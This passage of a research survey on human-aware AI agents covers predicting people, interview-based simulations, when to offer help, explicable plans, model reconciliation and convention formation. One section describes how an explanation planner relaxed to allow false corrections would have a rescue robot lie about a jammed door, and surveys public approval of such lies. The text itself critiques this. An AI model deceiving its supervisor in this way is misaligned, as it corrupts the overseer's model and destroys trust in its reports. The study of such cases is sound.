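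Another task gave players either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Psychologists designed the task to detect this difference, but Centaur did not reproduce it, even though its average score was close to people's (54.1 points against 52.8) and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues had used those two similarities to argue that Centaur behaves like a person.

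Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. The player has to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and notice when it changes. A specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at generating human-like ones. Far more often than people do, Centaur kept using old rules after they had changed and stopped using correct ones.

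Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this explains anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind must propose mechanisms and rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the true one. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested language models that had not been trained on the spaceship task and were told only how it works. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, which weakens the argument that a good fit reveals human-like processes inside a model. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the related claim that such systems are general across domains.

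Centaur's developers have answered parts of this. According to Orr and colleagues, the developers softened an early claim to have built the first true unified model of human cognition before the paper appeared in Nature. The published paper also reports a game in which Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict. This is some evidence that training made Centaur specifically human-like, though it doesn't rule out that other training data would have made it like something else. In later work, the same group tested Centaur on more unfamiliar tasks and found a clear gain, but those tests again measured prediction when the model was given the person's real earlier choices.

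For a human-aware agent, the failure to generate behaviour matters more than the lack of an explanation. An assistant can use a prediction without knowing why it is right. But to plan several steps ahead, it has to simulate how the person will respond to each of its actions in turn, without her real responses to correct the simulation.

### Post-training makes prediction worse

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report the later tests of Centaur in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, which contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants and includes more studies of children and more comparisons between cultures than its predecessor. They then compared base models with the assistants and other systems that developers had made from them by post-training.

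One transcript shows why predicting people might differ from assisting them. A participant had to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and marked "seaplane" as invented. To predict people well, a model must leave some probability for such slips, whereas developers train an assistant to give the right answer.

The researchers reported differences in NLL as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. All three kinds of post-training made predictions worse on average:

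| Post-training | Average loss of fit ($d$) |
|---|---|
| To follow instructions | 0.11 |
| To reason step by step | 0.14 |
| To process images | 0.07 |

These losses are small, but they appeared in almost every direct comparison across three families of openly available models: Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The average gap between Qwen's base models and their instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

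Post-training may make a model too sure of its answers, so that it underestimates how much people vary, but this cannot be the whole cause of the losses. Overconfidence alone should not change how often the model's most likely response matches people's choices, and Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often after post-training. The losses were largest in studies of language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models pick up people's biases and shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them.

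Further training can also improve predictions, although ordinary post-training made them worse. Centaur was produced by further training, which improved its predictions by 0.28 on average on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

Binz and colleagues also tested the popular practice of telling a model about the person it should imitate. They inserted a short mock interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education and, where available, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. This had almost no effect on predictions (−0.02 to 0.02), even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Perhaps the transcripts made the profile redundant, since a record of many of a child's choices may already contain the information her age would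 supply.

### Simulations of 1,052 people

Fuller information about a person can help systems predict what they will do. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults individually. They have since revised the study with a 2026 model. Each simulation could be checked against the real person's answers, unlike the invented characters in *Generative Agents* (2023), which the lead researcher had also worked on.

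Each participant spoke for about two hours with an automated interviewer, which asked about their life story and views on social issues. They then completed a personality test, played games for real money, took part in five experiments and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, or other information about the person, and told it to answer as that person would.

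The best-known result comes from the original version. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the simulations matched people's survey answers "85% as accurately" as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

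The revised paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. The last column below repeats the division with its average figures.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
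| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone, with no information about any individual, scores 75% on the scale that produced the famous 85%. The interviews account for the ten points of raw accuracy above that baseline. A system can also predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. If someone chooses between two answers at random, giving one of them 90% of the time, she will repeat her earlier answer only 82% of the time, while a system that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

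A conventional statistical method using demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6%, about the same as the best of these simulations. However, it had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, and the simulations did not.

The interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality, but not of what people did in games involving money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for predictions from demographic details, 0.29 for predictions from interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when the average choice was used for everyone. The simulations also favoured the highest-earning options more than people do, as the noisy-rational rule would with $\beta$ set too high.

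The null result from Psych-201 therefore conflicts with this study less than it appears to. Demographic details added almost nothing in either study. Binz and colleagues did not try long interviews, and most of their data are on task performance, which Park and colleagues' interviews did not help predict.

### Why an interview helps when a profile doesn't

Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, even after removing questions that duplicated the interview. For about four in ten, the interview gave some basis for inferring the answer. For example, if a participant says she is a full-time student, the model can infer she probably has no supervisor at work. A list of demographic details supports far fewer such inferences.

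When a model has too little detail about a person, it gives typical answers. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the participant 61% of the time, but with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, 75% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the participant 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations based on short descriptions that people had written themselves did no better than those based on demographics, and their answers leaned towards the stereotype for the person's age, gender, race and politics.

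Interviews shorter than two hours can still be useful. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but not the participant's way of speaking, gave 68.7%, so accuracy evidently depended much more on the content of the interviews than on the participants' wording.

The simulations predicted individuals accurately but misrepresented the group. Answers from the best simulations varied less than people's did, and they exaggerated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. Demographic simulations exaggerated them by a factor of 8.2. In one experiment, the treatment made no detectable difference to the human participants, but the demographic simulations showed a significant effect in one direction and the survey-based ones showed a significant effect in the other.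 After collecting the data and doing the first analyses, three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of this kind.

### Predicting a change of mind

A simulation of survey answers has to match people's opinions at only one point in time, but an agent that advises or argues with someone also has to predict how that person's opinion will change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again on the same five-point scale. Six language models each simulated every participant from a profile of that person's demographics and personality.

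When given the participant's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no overall lean towards agreement or disagreement, partly because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. GPT-5-Mini's errors averaged out to 0.01 of a step, but its prediction for an individual was typically off by 0.82 of a step. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was still off by 0.64.

All six models failed when they had to supply the starting opinions themselves. The profiles made no consistent difference. The simulated opinions changed more often than those of real participants, but usually by less. Most of the models overestimated how many people would end up neutral, and none could predict which comments people would find convincing. Such errors could accumulate in a simulation of a long online debate, even if the first round used real data, because each later round starts from the opinions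 produced by the previous one.

Another approach is to specify the rule by which a simulated person changes her mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models several such rules from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule. For a court deciding between guilt and innocence, it amounts to:

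$$\text{new odds of guilt} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{b} \times (\text{old odds of guilt})^{a}$$

The strength of evidence is how many times as likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. With $a = b = 1$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a court starts with a 20% probability of guilt, or odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence of strength 8. A Bayesian court moves to 67%. A court that underuses evidence, with $b = 0.5$, moves to 41%, and one that neglects its starting point, with $a = 0.5$, moves to 80%.

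Using evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow these rules approximately when prompted, while small ones needed training. They also trained small models to persuade simulated courts. Practicing against courts with different rules made these models 2.5% to 12% more effective at shifting beliefs than practicing against Bayesian courts alone. Varied partners had also helped in Overcooked. The researchers checked the simulated courts mainly against the equations, so it is unclear how closely any rule matches real jurors. Lowering $b$ makes everyone move less, but Pohl and colleagues observed that many people don't move and a few move a long way. To reproduce that pattern, a simulation would probably need a mixture of people with different settings.

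### The people hardest to predict

A model that defaults to the typical answer will be least accurate for people who are not typical. Park and colleagues looked for this by comparing survey accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups. With demographic details alone, the gap was 7.9 percentage points across political views, 6.9 across levels of education and 3.7 across incomes. Using interviews and surveys together reduced the gaps to 5.2, 2.7 and 2.6 points. The participants may account for some of the remaining gaps, since groups also differed in how consistently they answered, by 5.2 points across political views.

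Richer information did not improve accuracy equally for all groups. The accuracy gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article about the original version, Park said that interviews made models less likely to make "race-based generalizations". In the revised results, the accuracy gap between racial groups was 1.8 points wider for simulations built from interviews alone than for those built from demographic information. Interviews may still reduce stereotyping, but they did not make accuracy more equal by race. Accuracy barely differed by gender with any kind of information.

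The study provided the least evidence about people who rarely take part in such research. Adults who had not finished high school made up 2.3% of the sample, compared with a target of 10.6%, and every participant had to be willing to talk to a machine in English for two hours.

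## When to help, conform or explain

An agent that estimates an 80% chance that someone wants coffee still has to decide whether to make it. That decision depends on how much she would gain from the coffee and how much an unwanted cup would annoy her. If the agent acts, it may have to choose between doing what she expects and doing something else that it then has to explain.

### A threshold for offering help

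In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a rule for acting on an uncertain guess about a person's goal. He used it in LookOut, an experimental Microsoft assistant that read the email its user had open and offered to put meetings in her calendar. Let $p$ be the probability that she has the goal $G$, and $u$ the value to her of each outcome when the agent acts ($A$) or doesn't ($\neg A$). The expected values are:

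$$\text{act:}\quad p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$\text{wait:}\quad p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The agent should act when the first is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Here $b = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$ is what she gains from help she wants, and $c = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)$ is what she loses from help she doesn't want. If she gains 1 from wanted help and loses 3 from unwanted help, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% sure she wants help.

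The threshold rises to 90% if the user is concentrating on something else and would lose 9 from being interrupted. It falls if she is in a hurry and would lose more by doing the job herself.

The rule can give the wrong answer if the agent's probability is wrong. In the office with the coffee machine and the kettle, an agent that assumed $\beta = 2$ would be 88% sure after one step to the left that the person wanted coffee, and would start making it. If people there behave as $\beta = 0.5$ implies, the real chance is 62%, and helping loses about half a point on average ($0.62 \times 1 - 0.38 \times 3 = -0.52$). Even after two steps, the chance is only 73%, so the agent should still wait.

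Horvitz adds a third option, which is to ask the person whether she wants help. Asking usually gains a little less than acting when she does, and loses much less when she doesn't. Suppose a question gains 0.8 in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second. The agent should then stay silent if the probability that she wants help is below about 38%, ask if it is between 38% and 93%, and act without asking only if it is above 93%. Without the option of asking, the threshold for acting was 75%.

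LookOut had these three responses. Its text classifier was trained on about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 that weren't. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, because a vague but correct guess leaves the user less to undo. Horvitz timed several users and found that they spent longer on longer messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. If the user ignored its question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could change the values or set the thresholds themselves, although setting a threshold of 75% amounts to deciding that unwanted help is three times as bad as wanted help is good.

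### Assistants that step in early

A language-model assistant may not have an explicit threshold for intervening, but researchers can observe when it intervenes. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared models and people as they monitored a student's reasoning and could step in. The models intervened 94% of the time and the people 74%. The models typically stepped in about a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and the people about three quarters of the way through.

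With the full context, the models intervened 23 percentage points less often and considerably later, while people's behaviour changed little. The models therefore stepped in more often and sooner when they had less context, which is the opposite of what they should do if unwanted help does harm. The comparison doesn't show that people's timing was better for the student, since an early correction can save wasted work. People also sometimes spoke up only to praise or confirm an answer.

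Asking clarifying questions may have a drawback that Horvitz's calculation leaves out. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants whose assistant asked clarifying questions before answering felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also made fewer requests afterwards to fit the answer to their preferences. But they reported fewer errors in the answer. That difference was only descriptive, so it may be due to chance. If it holds up, a good question can make people less inclined to check the assistant's answer, and a designer who counts only the time users spend replying to the question will underestimate the downside of asking it.

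In a group, the agent also has to consider whether somebody else will deal with the problem. *ProACT* (2026) gives criteria for an assistant that follows a group conversation. The assistant should stay silent if the evidence of a problem is weak, or if people are making progress, have already asked the necessary question or are fixing the problem themselves. It should speak only when a problem, such as a forgotten constraint or a discussion going in circles, remains unresolved and a short message to the group would probably help. A language model applied these criteria to produce preliminary labels for example conversations, so the labels reflect a sensible policy but don't show whether interrupting helped anyone.

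### Doing what the person expects

So far the agent has needed only its model of the person. To avoid alarming her the way the kitchen robot did with the knife, it also has to consider her model of the agent. Zahedi and colleagues distinguish "model-following" behaviour, where the agent fits its actions to the other party's beliefs, from "model-communication", where it tries to change those beliefs.

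Explicable behaviour is the first of these. Kambhampati defines it as a trade-off between how good a plan is for the agent and how far it departs from the plan the person expects. A simple way to write this is:

$$\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\;\big[\,C(\pi, M^R) + \lambda\, d(\pi, \pi')\,\big]$$

$C(\pi, M^R)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to the agent's own model, $\pi'$ is the plan the person expects, $d$ is the distance between the two plans, and $\lambda$ is the weight the agent gives to the person's expectations, which it ignores when $\lambda = 0$.

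Distance can be defined in several ways. An agent can learn it from people's judgements of how strange various plans look. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, instead base it on cost and call a plan explicable if, as far as the person knows, hardly any other plan would have a lower cost. This allows for the person finding several plans equally sensible. They also describe a robot that has just received new manoeuvres in a software update. It could keep using its old, less efficient ones for a while and introduce the new ones gradually to avoid frightening its user.

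### Finding the smallest correction

When the plan a person expects is too inefficient or impossible, the agent can follow its own plan and correct the person's model instead. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) called this model reconciliation. Earlier planning programs had justified their plans using their own models, which is little help to someone with a different model.

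One example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple if it doesn't tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so she doesn't understand why it tucks its arm first. Her model of the robot lacks three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

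A program searches for an explanation by starting from her model and adding true corrections. After each addition it works out the best plan under the corrected model. If the robot told her only that driving requires a lowered torso, she would expect it to crouch, and the tucked arm would still look pointless. If it told her only that driving requires a tucked arm, she could find no better plan than the one the robot is following, so the search stops there. In symbols, it looks for the smallest set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ for which

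$$C(\pi^*, M_h^R + \mathcal{E}) = \min_{\pi}\, C(\pi, M_h^R + \mathcal{E})$$

where $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book-length account of the approach, defines an explanation by this same condition.

Later information can undermine a minimal explanation. Suppose a robot explains a detour by reporting that rubble blocks the usual corridor. If its supervisor later hears that a collapsed wall has opened a short cut, but not that rubble blocks the short cut too, the detour will look foolish again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no further true correction can undermine. There may also be several minimal explanations of the same length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value such theoretically equivalent corrections differently, so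 an agent can't choose among them just by counting corrections. The basic method also assumes that the agent already knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the agent. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

### The rescue robot

Kambhampati illustrates all the options with one search-and-rescue example. A robot is searching a damaged building for injured people, while its human commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. The robot finds debris blocking the shortest route, which the commander expects it to take. It can clear the debris or go another way. The numbers in this table are invented.

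| Option | Work and travel | Surprise | Message | Total | Total if the message costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the expected route | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Take a detour silently | 14 | 12 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Take a detour and explain | 14 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 26 |

Explaining is clearly better when the penalty for sending a message is small. Clearing the route carries a penalty 11 points higher than going round, so conforming becomes better once the message penalty exceeds 11. If it is 12, perhaps because the radio link is poor, conforming is better by one point, and the robot shifts the debris.

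The planning method in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* makes this choice while it is still looking for a plan. It minimises

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \times \big(\text{cost of the plan} - \text{cost of the robot's best plan}\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections. A high $\alpha$ makes inefficiency expensive and leads to more explaining, and a low one leads to more conforming. The method never considers the silent detour, because it accepts only plans that will make sense to the person once she has heard the explanation. It can also compromise, with a somewhat costlier plan that takes less explaining. In a later experiment on rescue maps, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections, compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none.

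The formula counts only the robot's effort, not the effort the commander puts into understanding a message or checking a plan that is supposed to need no explanation.

### How people used the explanations

That experiment was one of two in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up with nearly the same title as the original paper. In the other, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve of the students had only to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers also told the other 10 to use as little information as possible, and those students mostly produced minimal explanations like the algorithm's. People can evidently explain this way, but the study is weak evidence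 that they would choose to be so brief. Many students in the first group also added written remarks, some comparing the plan with the alternatives. Participants were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

In the experiment with the rescue maps, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best possible. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Players who asked for explanations usually went on to judge correctly. They asked much less often when the plan was already the best on their own map, as the theory predicts, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the game, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. Some players asked far more readily than others,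 so a robot would have to fit $\alpha$ to each user.

Most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, the robot never proposed a plan it couldn't carry out, so the game couldn't show whether explanations would also help people distrust a robot when they should.

The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its content. In *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), 150 online participants supervised a simulated rover and picked out questionable actions, some of which the researchers had inserted at random. Participants appeared to trust the rover more when it spread its explanations throughout the plan than when it gave them all at once.

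### When a lie is the shortest explanation

Suppose the rescue robot's message adds 12 points to the total because it reports six piles of rubble at 2 points each. The robot could justify the detour just as well with one false statement, that a door on the expected route has jammed. This would add only 2 points, reducing the total from 26 to 16. Lying then beats both honest options because the total includes no penalty for falsehood.

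The original algorithm avoids this because it allows only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, point out that a designer can get such lies just by relaxing that constraint. This requires no malice or misunderstood goal, and the robot may be serving exactly the purpose its team gave it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 online participants what they thought of this, using three cases. In one, a rescuer falsely reports an area as already searched, to steer a teammate elsewhere. In another, the rescuer tells a lie like the one about the door, because the truth would take longer. In the third, the rescuer silently blocks the teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door the rescuer wants to use. Of the participants, 49 imagined doing this to a human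 teammate, 50 judged a robot that did it to a human, and 48 imagined doing it to a robot.

Participants split into two camps over the false search report, regardless of who made it or whether the teammate would find out. They were more tolerant of the white lie, and about 60% approved of it when a robot was deceived. Approval disappeared when they learned that the teammate would probably discover the lie, unless the teammate was a robot. Overall, they judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so.

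Participants were more comfortable with an explanation that was true but wasn't the real reason for a decision. An example is saying that the map showed no connection between two parts of the building when the planner had never reasoned in those terms. Only 15% objected to a human giving such an explanation to another human, and support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave it. A ban on false statements would permit this kind of explanation, although it misrepresents how the robot reached its decision.

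Chakraborti and Kambhampati's evidence is too thin to support their conclusion that the public is, at least in the abstract, positive towards lying for the greater good. Participants were told, in the statements they rated, that the untruth improved the team's performance or explained the plan more effectively, and a real robot could seldom be sure of either. They also didn't have to imagine being the person the robot misled, which is the position an assistant's user would be in.

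The paper cites medicine as a precedent, since doctors have long debated whether to withhold the truth for a patient's good. Support for doing so has fallen among both doctors and patients. A placebo works only while the patient trusts the doctor, and the philosopher Sissela Bok called the gradual loss of that trust "cumulative harm". Model reconciliation also depends on trust, because the commander corrects her map on the robot's word. If she learns that it sometimes falsely reports jammed doors, she will stop believing its true reports too.

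## How agents learn conventions and social norms

The rescue commander expected her robot to take the short corridor because of what her map showed. People also have many expectations that aren't about a particular robot. They expect anyone coming towards them to pass on the usual side, and anyone joining a queue to go to the back. Passing on a particular side is a convention, because it solves a coordination problem that people could have solved another way. Going to the back of the queue is also a social norm, a shared standard of what is appropriate, and people disapprove of anyone who ignores it. An agent that works among people has to learn both conventions and norms.

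### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. If they have always met at one of them, Luigi's, each has a reason to go there again, because each expects the other to.

Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers everyone to follow as long as nearly everyone does. There must also be another regularity that would have worked instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States is an example. A convention can exist without anyone having agreed to it.

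Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one frustrates other people's preferences as well as her own, and they reproach her for it. Margaret Gilbert objected that his account still leaves out the sense that people ought to conform, because a tendency to become a norm doesn't make a convention normative in itself. In her example, sending a thank-you note after a dinner party is still the convention in some circles, although hardly anyone does it. An agent that learns only by watching what people do would never discover that it should send the note.

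### The lever game

In Overcooked, agents trained only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, did badly with people. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever, and they receive its reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

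In self-play, one agent might settle on the fourth lever and another, trained separately, on the seventh. Each has a private convention that earns 1 every time with a copy of itself, but the two agents score nothing together. Since nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, a player choosing among them has a one in nine chance of matching a stranger who does the same, for an average reward of about 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, they get 0.9. Self-play never leads to that choice, because an agent can earn 1 by coordinating with a copy of itself.

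Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes what the agent tries to maximise during training:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

$J$ is the average reward when the two players use strategies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. $\Phi$ is the set of all relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and $\phi$ is one of them, drawn at random. In the lever game, a relabelling can swap any of the nine equal levers, so an agent that always chooses the fourth is paired with a partner who is equally likely to choose any of the nine. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same reward, so the agent learns to choose it.

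Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play agents did. In preliminary results, they also scored higher with people.

The reward of 0.9 depends on the stranger reasoning the same way. Suppose a person chooses the odd lever with probability $q$ and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. The odd lever then earns the agent $0.9q$ on average and any other lever earns $(1-q)/9$, so the odd lever is better only if $q$ is above about 11%. Other-play is a sensible default with a stranger, but it deliberately ignores cues that people use to coordinate, so it can't supply the conventions they already share. Two friends who lose each other in New York can each head for a landmark they expect the other to think of, and players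 facing a row of levers might both try the first. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that the original proof of other-play's optimality was informal, and sets out a stricter version of the problem, also without labels.

### Language models that agree on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examined whether language models would form conventions among themselves. Each group normally consisted of 24 copies of one model. At every step, the software paired two of them at random, showed each a list of ten letters in random order and asked it to pick one. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included a record of the agent's last five rounds but didn't mention that the agent belonged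 to a group.

With all four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter. With three of the models, this took about 15 rounds or fewer. Groups as large as 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, partly because individual agents already had preferences. When they could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A. But groups also developed preferences that their members had not shown at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in its first round, which is consistent with chance. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M, also without a match, returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents were choosing M 56% of the time, and its successes then led more of them to adopt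 it. Testing one agent before it had any history would have missed this bias.

The researchers then introduced agents that always used a rival letter into groups that had already settled on one letter. If there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups that began with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. An earlier laboratory experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

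Critics argued that the results were equivalent to data leakage, meaning that the models might be reproducing something from their training text, and that repeating a word under these rules was trivial for an agent. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how models behave in a standard experiment, and that the criticism overlooked the collective bias and the tipping points. The bias is the better evidence, because an agent that has read about naming games might know to repeat a successful word, but that would not explain why it prefers M to Q after two failures.

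The experiment provides little evidence about conventions between people and machines. No people took part, and each group contained copies of a single model, so the setup was closer to self-play than to a meeting between strangers. Ashery and colleagues left groups that mix people and models to future work. The thresholds therefore don't show how many users it would take to change an assistant's habits, or whether an assistant that used the same expression with millions of people could change their habits.

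### Shorthand between partners

People who keep referring to the same thing develop their own conventions. Psychologists study this with a game that Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs described in 1986. One player describes a picture, the other picks it out from a set, and they go through the set several times. A speaker might begin with "the one like a man kneeling with a parcel on his head" and end with "parcel man". The short name works because the partners remember the long description, so it would not make sense to a newcomer.

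*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) tested models on a version of the game with six repetitions. The strongest models of the time, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, could gradually shorten their messages if the prompt explained that they should, but they kept changing their wording. The shorter messages saved the speaker some effort, but the listener had to interpret a new description each time.

Further training helps models form conventions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found the same weakness in every ready-made model it tested, in a game played with words instead of pictures. After additional training, the models' messages became shorter and more consistent with repetition. The trained models were slightly less accurate than the originals at first, but came close to them by the end.

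Researchers have tried different sources of training data. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes one project that used television scripts, selecting passages where characters referred repeatedly to the same thing. The paper's own method trains models on simulated games they play with each other. After training, the models adapt to a new partner using only the conversation, without further changes to their parameters. These studies show that developers can train a model to form shorthand, but they don't show how well today's assistants do it, because they all predate the current generation.

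### Checking that the other person has understood

Shorthand depends on grounding, the work speakers do to establish that they have understood each other. They say "I see", ask what a word meant, or correct a misunderstanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured how often language models did this when playing an expert listener. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behavior in real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

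Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns. The language models did so in 2%, the same rate as people playing assistants. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants in how much they said, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the assistant when the assistant was a person.

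Users also often had to correct the models. About 18% of their turns repaired a misunderstanding, compared with 3% when the assistant was human. In the ChatGPT records, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the user's previous turn had too. But the comparison is rough, because people brought different tasks to human assistants and an automatic classifier labelled the turns in all three collections.

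Shaikh and colleagues turned 1,740 of the ChatGPT requests into a test called Rifts. For each request, the assistant should ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up question or simply answer, depending on what the user was likely to do next. Ready-made models chose correctly 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when they only had to answer, but asked the appropriate kind of question in just 2% of the other cases. The newest model tested was o3-mini, from early 2025.

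The researchers also trained a small model to predict, from a request alone, whether the user would soon need to clarify something. When it predicted that they would, the researchers added an instruction to ask a question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Shaikh and colleagues had used similar forecasters to select the test's requests, keeping those for which the forecasters' predictions were correct and most confident.

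Rifts also assumes that if a user is likely to clarify something later, the assistant should ask about it first. Rifts counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, but some users would prefer a short list of causes to a question about their symptoms. Horvitz's calculation would compare the benefits of asking with the drawbacks, and Rifts doesn't measure either.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

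Good manners also depend on the situation. To test models on this, researchers ask them to estimate how appropriate people consider an action, then compare the estimates with people's actual ratings.

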